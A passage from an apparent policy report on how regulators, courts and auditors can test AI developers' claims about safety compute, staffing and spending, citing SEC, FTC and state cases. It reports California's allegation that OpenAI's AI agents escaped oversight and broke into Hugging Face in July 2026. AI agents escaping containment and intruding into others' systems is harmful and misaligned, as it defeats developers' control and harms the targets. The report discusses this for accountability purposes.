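| "We intend to spend more on safety next year" | A statement of intent, false if the company had no such intention |
| "We believe our safety staffing is adequate" | An opinion, misleading if the company left out that its own safety team had said otherwise |
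| "We estimate that 6% of research compute went to safety work" | An estimate, misleading if nobody had examined the logs |
| "6% of research compute went to safety work" | A fact, false if the records show 2% under the company's own definition |

The rows on opinions and estimates follow a 2015 Supreme Court decision about Omnicare, a pharmacy company. The court held that an honest opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion.

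After listing, a company gets some statutory protection for forecasts, including pledges, if it attaches meaningful warnings. That protection doesn't cover an initial public offering, so a developer that put something like OpenAI's 20% pledge in its first prospectus would take a larger risk than one that made the same pledge a year later.

### Earlier cases over AI claims

In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases over exaggerated AI claims, against two small investment advisers. Delphia had said it used its clients' data and machine learning to choose investments, but it hadn't built the system it described. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither admitted or denied the findings.

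The cases are a limited precedent for AI developers. The SEC relied on rules for investment advisers, who must be able to substantiate the factual claims in their advertisements when the SEC asks. Ordinary companies that sell shares have no equivalent duty. The cases also concerned whether a company used AI at all, which is easier to establish than how much of its compute went to safety.

A 2025 case is closer because it concerned a percentage. The SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising over $42 million by claiming that AI completed users' purchases. According to the prosecutors, contractors did the work and the true automation rate was effectively zero. Nate was a private company, so the case also shows that an unlisted developer can face securities charges over what it tells investors.

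Plaintiffs began filing cases about safety in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, alleging that they concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal warnings. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation under its deceptive practices law. At least eight states now have cases against OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users. These suits are about what the product does to people, so they don't settle how a court would treat a false claim about safety compute.

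### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it, so a developer would need evidence before advertising that it devotes 6% of its resources to safety.

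In 2025 the FTC applied this rule to Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. Independent testing put the accuracy at 53%. Workado agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence. A false claim about safety share might be harder to pursue, because the FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to customers. A business choosing between two AI models could plausibly care about that share, but a technical post meant for policymakers is further from ordinary advertising.

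The FTC opened its investigation of AI developers in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It has since subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and it reportedly plans to question top executives. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the subpoenas as requesting marketing materials, documents about security incidents and safeguards, and content about privacy policies. That description doesn't mention claims about compute, staff or spending, but the request for marketing materials could cover such claims if the companies used them to win customers.

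At the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, Broadband Breakfast). Even if it finds one, it usually can't impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive statement. It normally seeks an order first, then penalties if the company violates the order, as it did with Facebook, which paid $5 billion.

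### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations.

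The complaint's introduction describes misleading statements about monitoring and containment, not about how much compute, staff or money OpenAI gives to safety. But the state also accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Budgets and refused requests for compute would be relevant to that accusation, so the case could reveal resource records even if no claim about resources is in dispute.

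Since the attack, OpenAI has said that it is "investing significantly more" in intervening quickly when its models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The statement gives no amount, period or starting point, so a court might well treat it as too vague to be false. If OpenAI had said that it had doubled the compute for monitoring since July, the state could have asked for the logs to check the claim.

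California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. At that rate, it would take 400 violations to match SB 53's $1 million maximum for one. But a court can count each misleading communication separately, and in 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. A developer that repeated a false claim about the share of its resources devoted to safety in many advertisements could therefore owe far more under the older law.

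### What an investigator can compel

Unlike an engaged practitioner, an investigator can ask a court to order the developer to produce usage logs.

| | Investigator | Engaged practitioner |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and budgets | Can subpoena them | Can request them under the contract |
| Cloud providers' records | Can subpoena the provider | Needs the developer's permission |
| Staff | Can question them under oath, including former employees | Can interview those who agree to talk |
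| If the developer refuses | Can go to court | Can qualify the conclusion, disclaim one or withdraw |
| Results | May stay confidential unless there is a case | Go to the report's intended readers |

A subpoena can be slow to produce information. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* dates California's subpoena of OpenAI to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI had supplied only public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications by mid-November. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. With Anthropic's cooperation, METR saw more of that company's internal data in 11 weeks than California says it got from OpenAI by subpoena.

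Investigators also usually start from a suspected violation, so they are unlikely to examine a safety share that nobody has challenged, and the lack of an investigation doesn't mean the share is right. A practitioner tests the claim whether or not anyone suspects it. The FTC, however, can order companies to file special reports without suspecting them of anything, and it used that power in 2024 to study partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. It could order every large developer to report its safety compute under a single definition, which no practitioner could do, though someone would still have to test the answers.

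Either kind of check depends on surviving records. A coalition of state attorneys general has demanded that OpenAI preserve all potentially relevant documents about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. That demand wouldn't necessarily cover the logs supporting an unrelated safety share. A practitioner can ask a developer to keep those logs but can't stop it from deleting them once the engagement ends.

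An investigator can also subpoena the practitioner's working papers, because federal law gives accountants no general privilege to withhold them. A developer that commissions assurance therefore creates a record that the government might later use against it. This may deter some developers, although one that has counted its safety resources carefully would have the best evidence that it made its claim in good faith.
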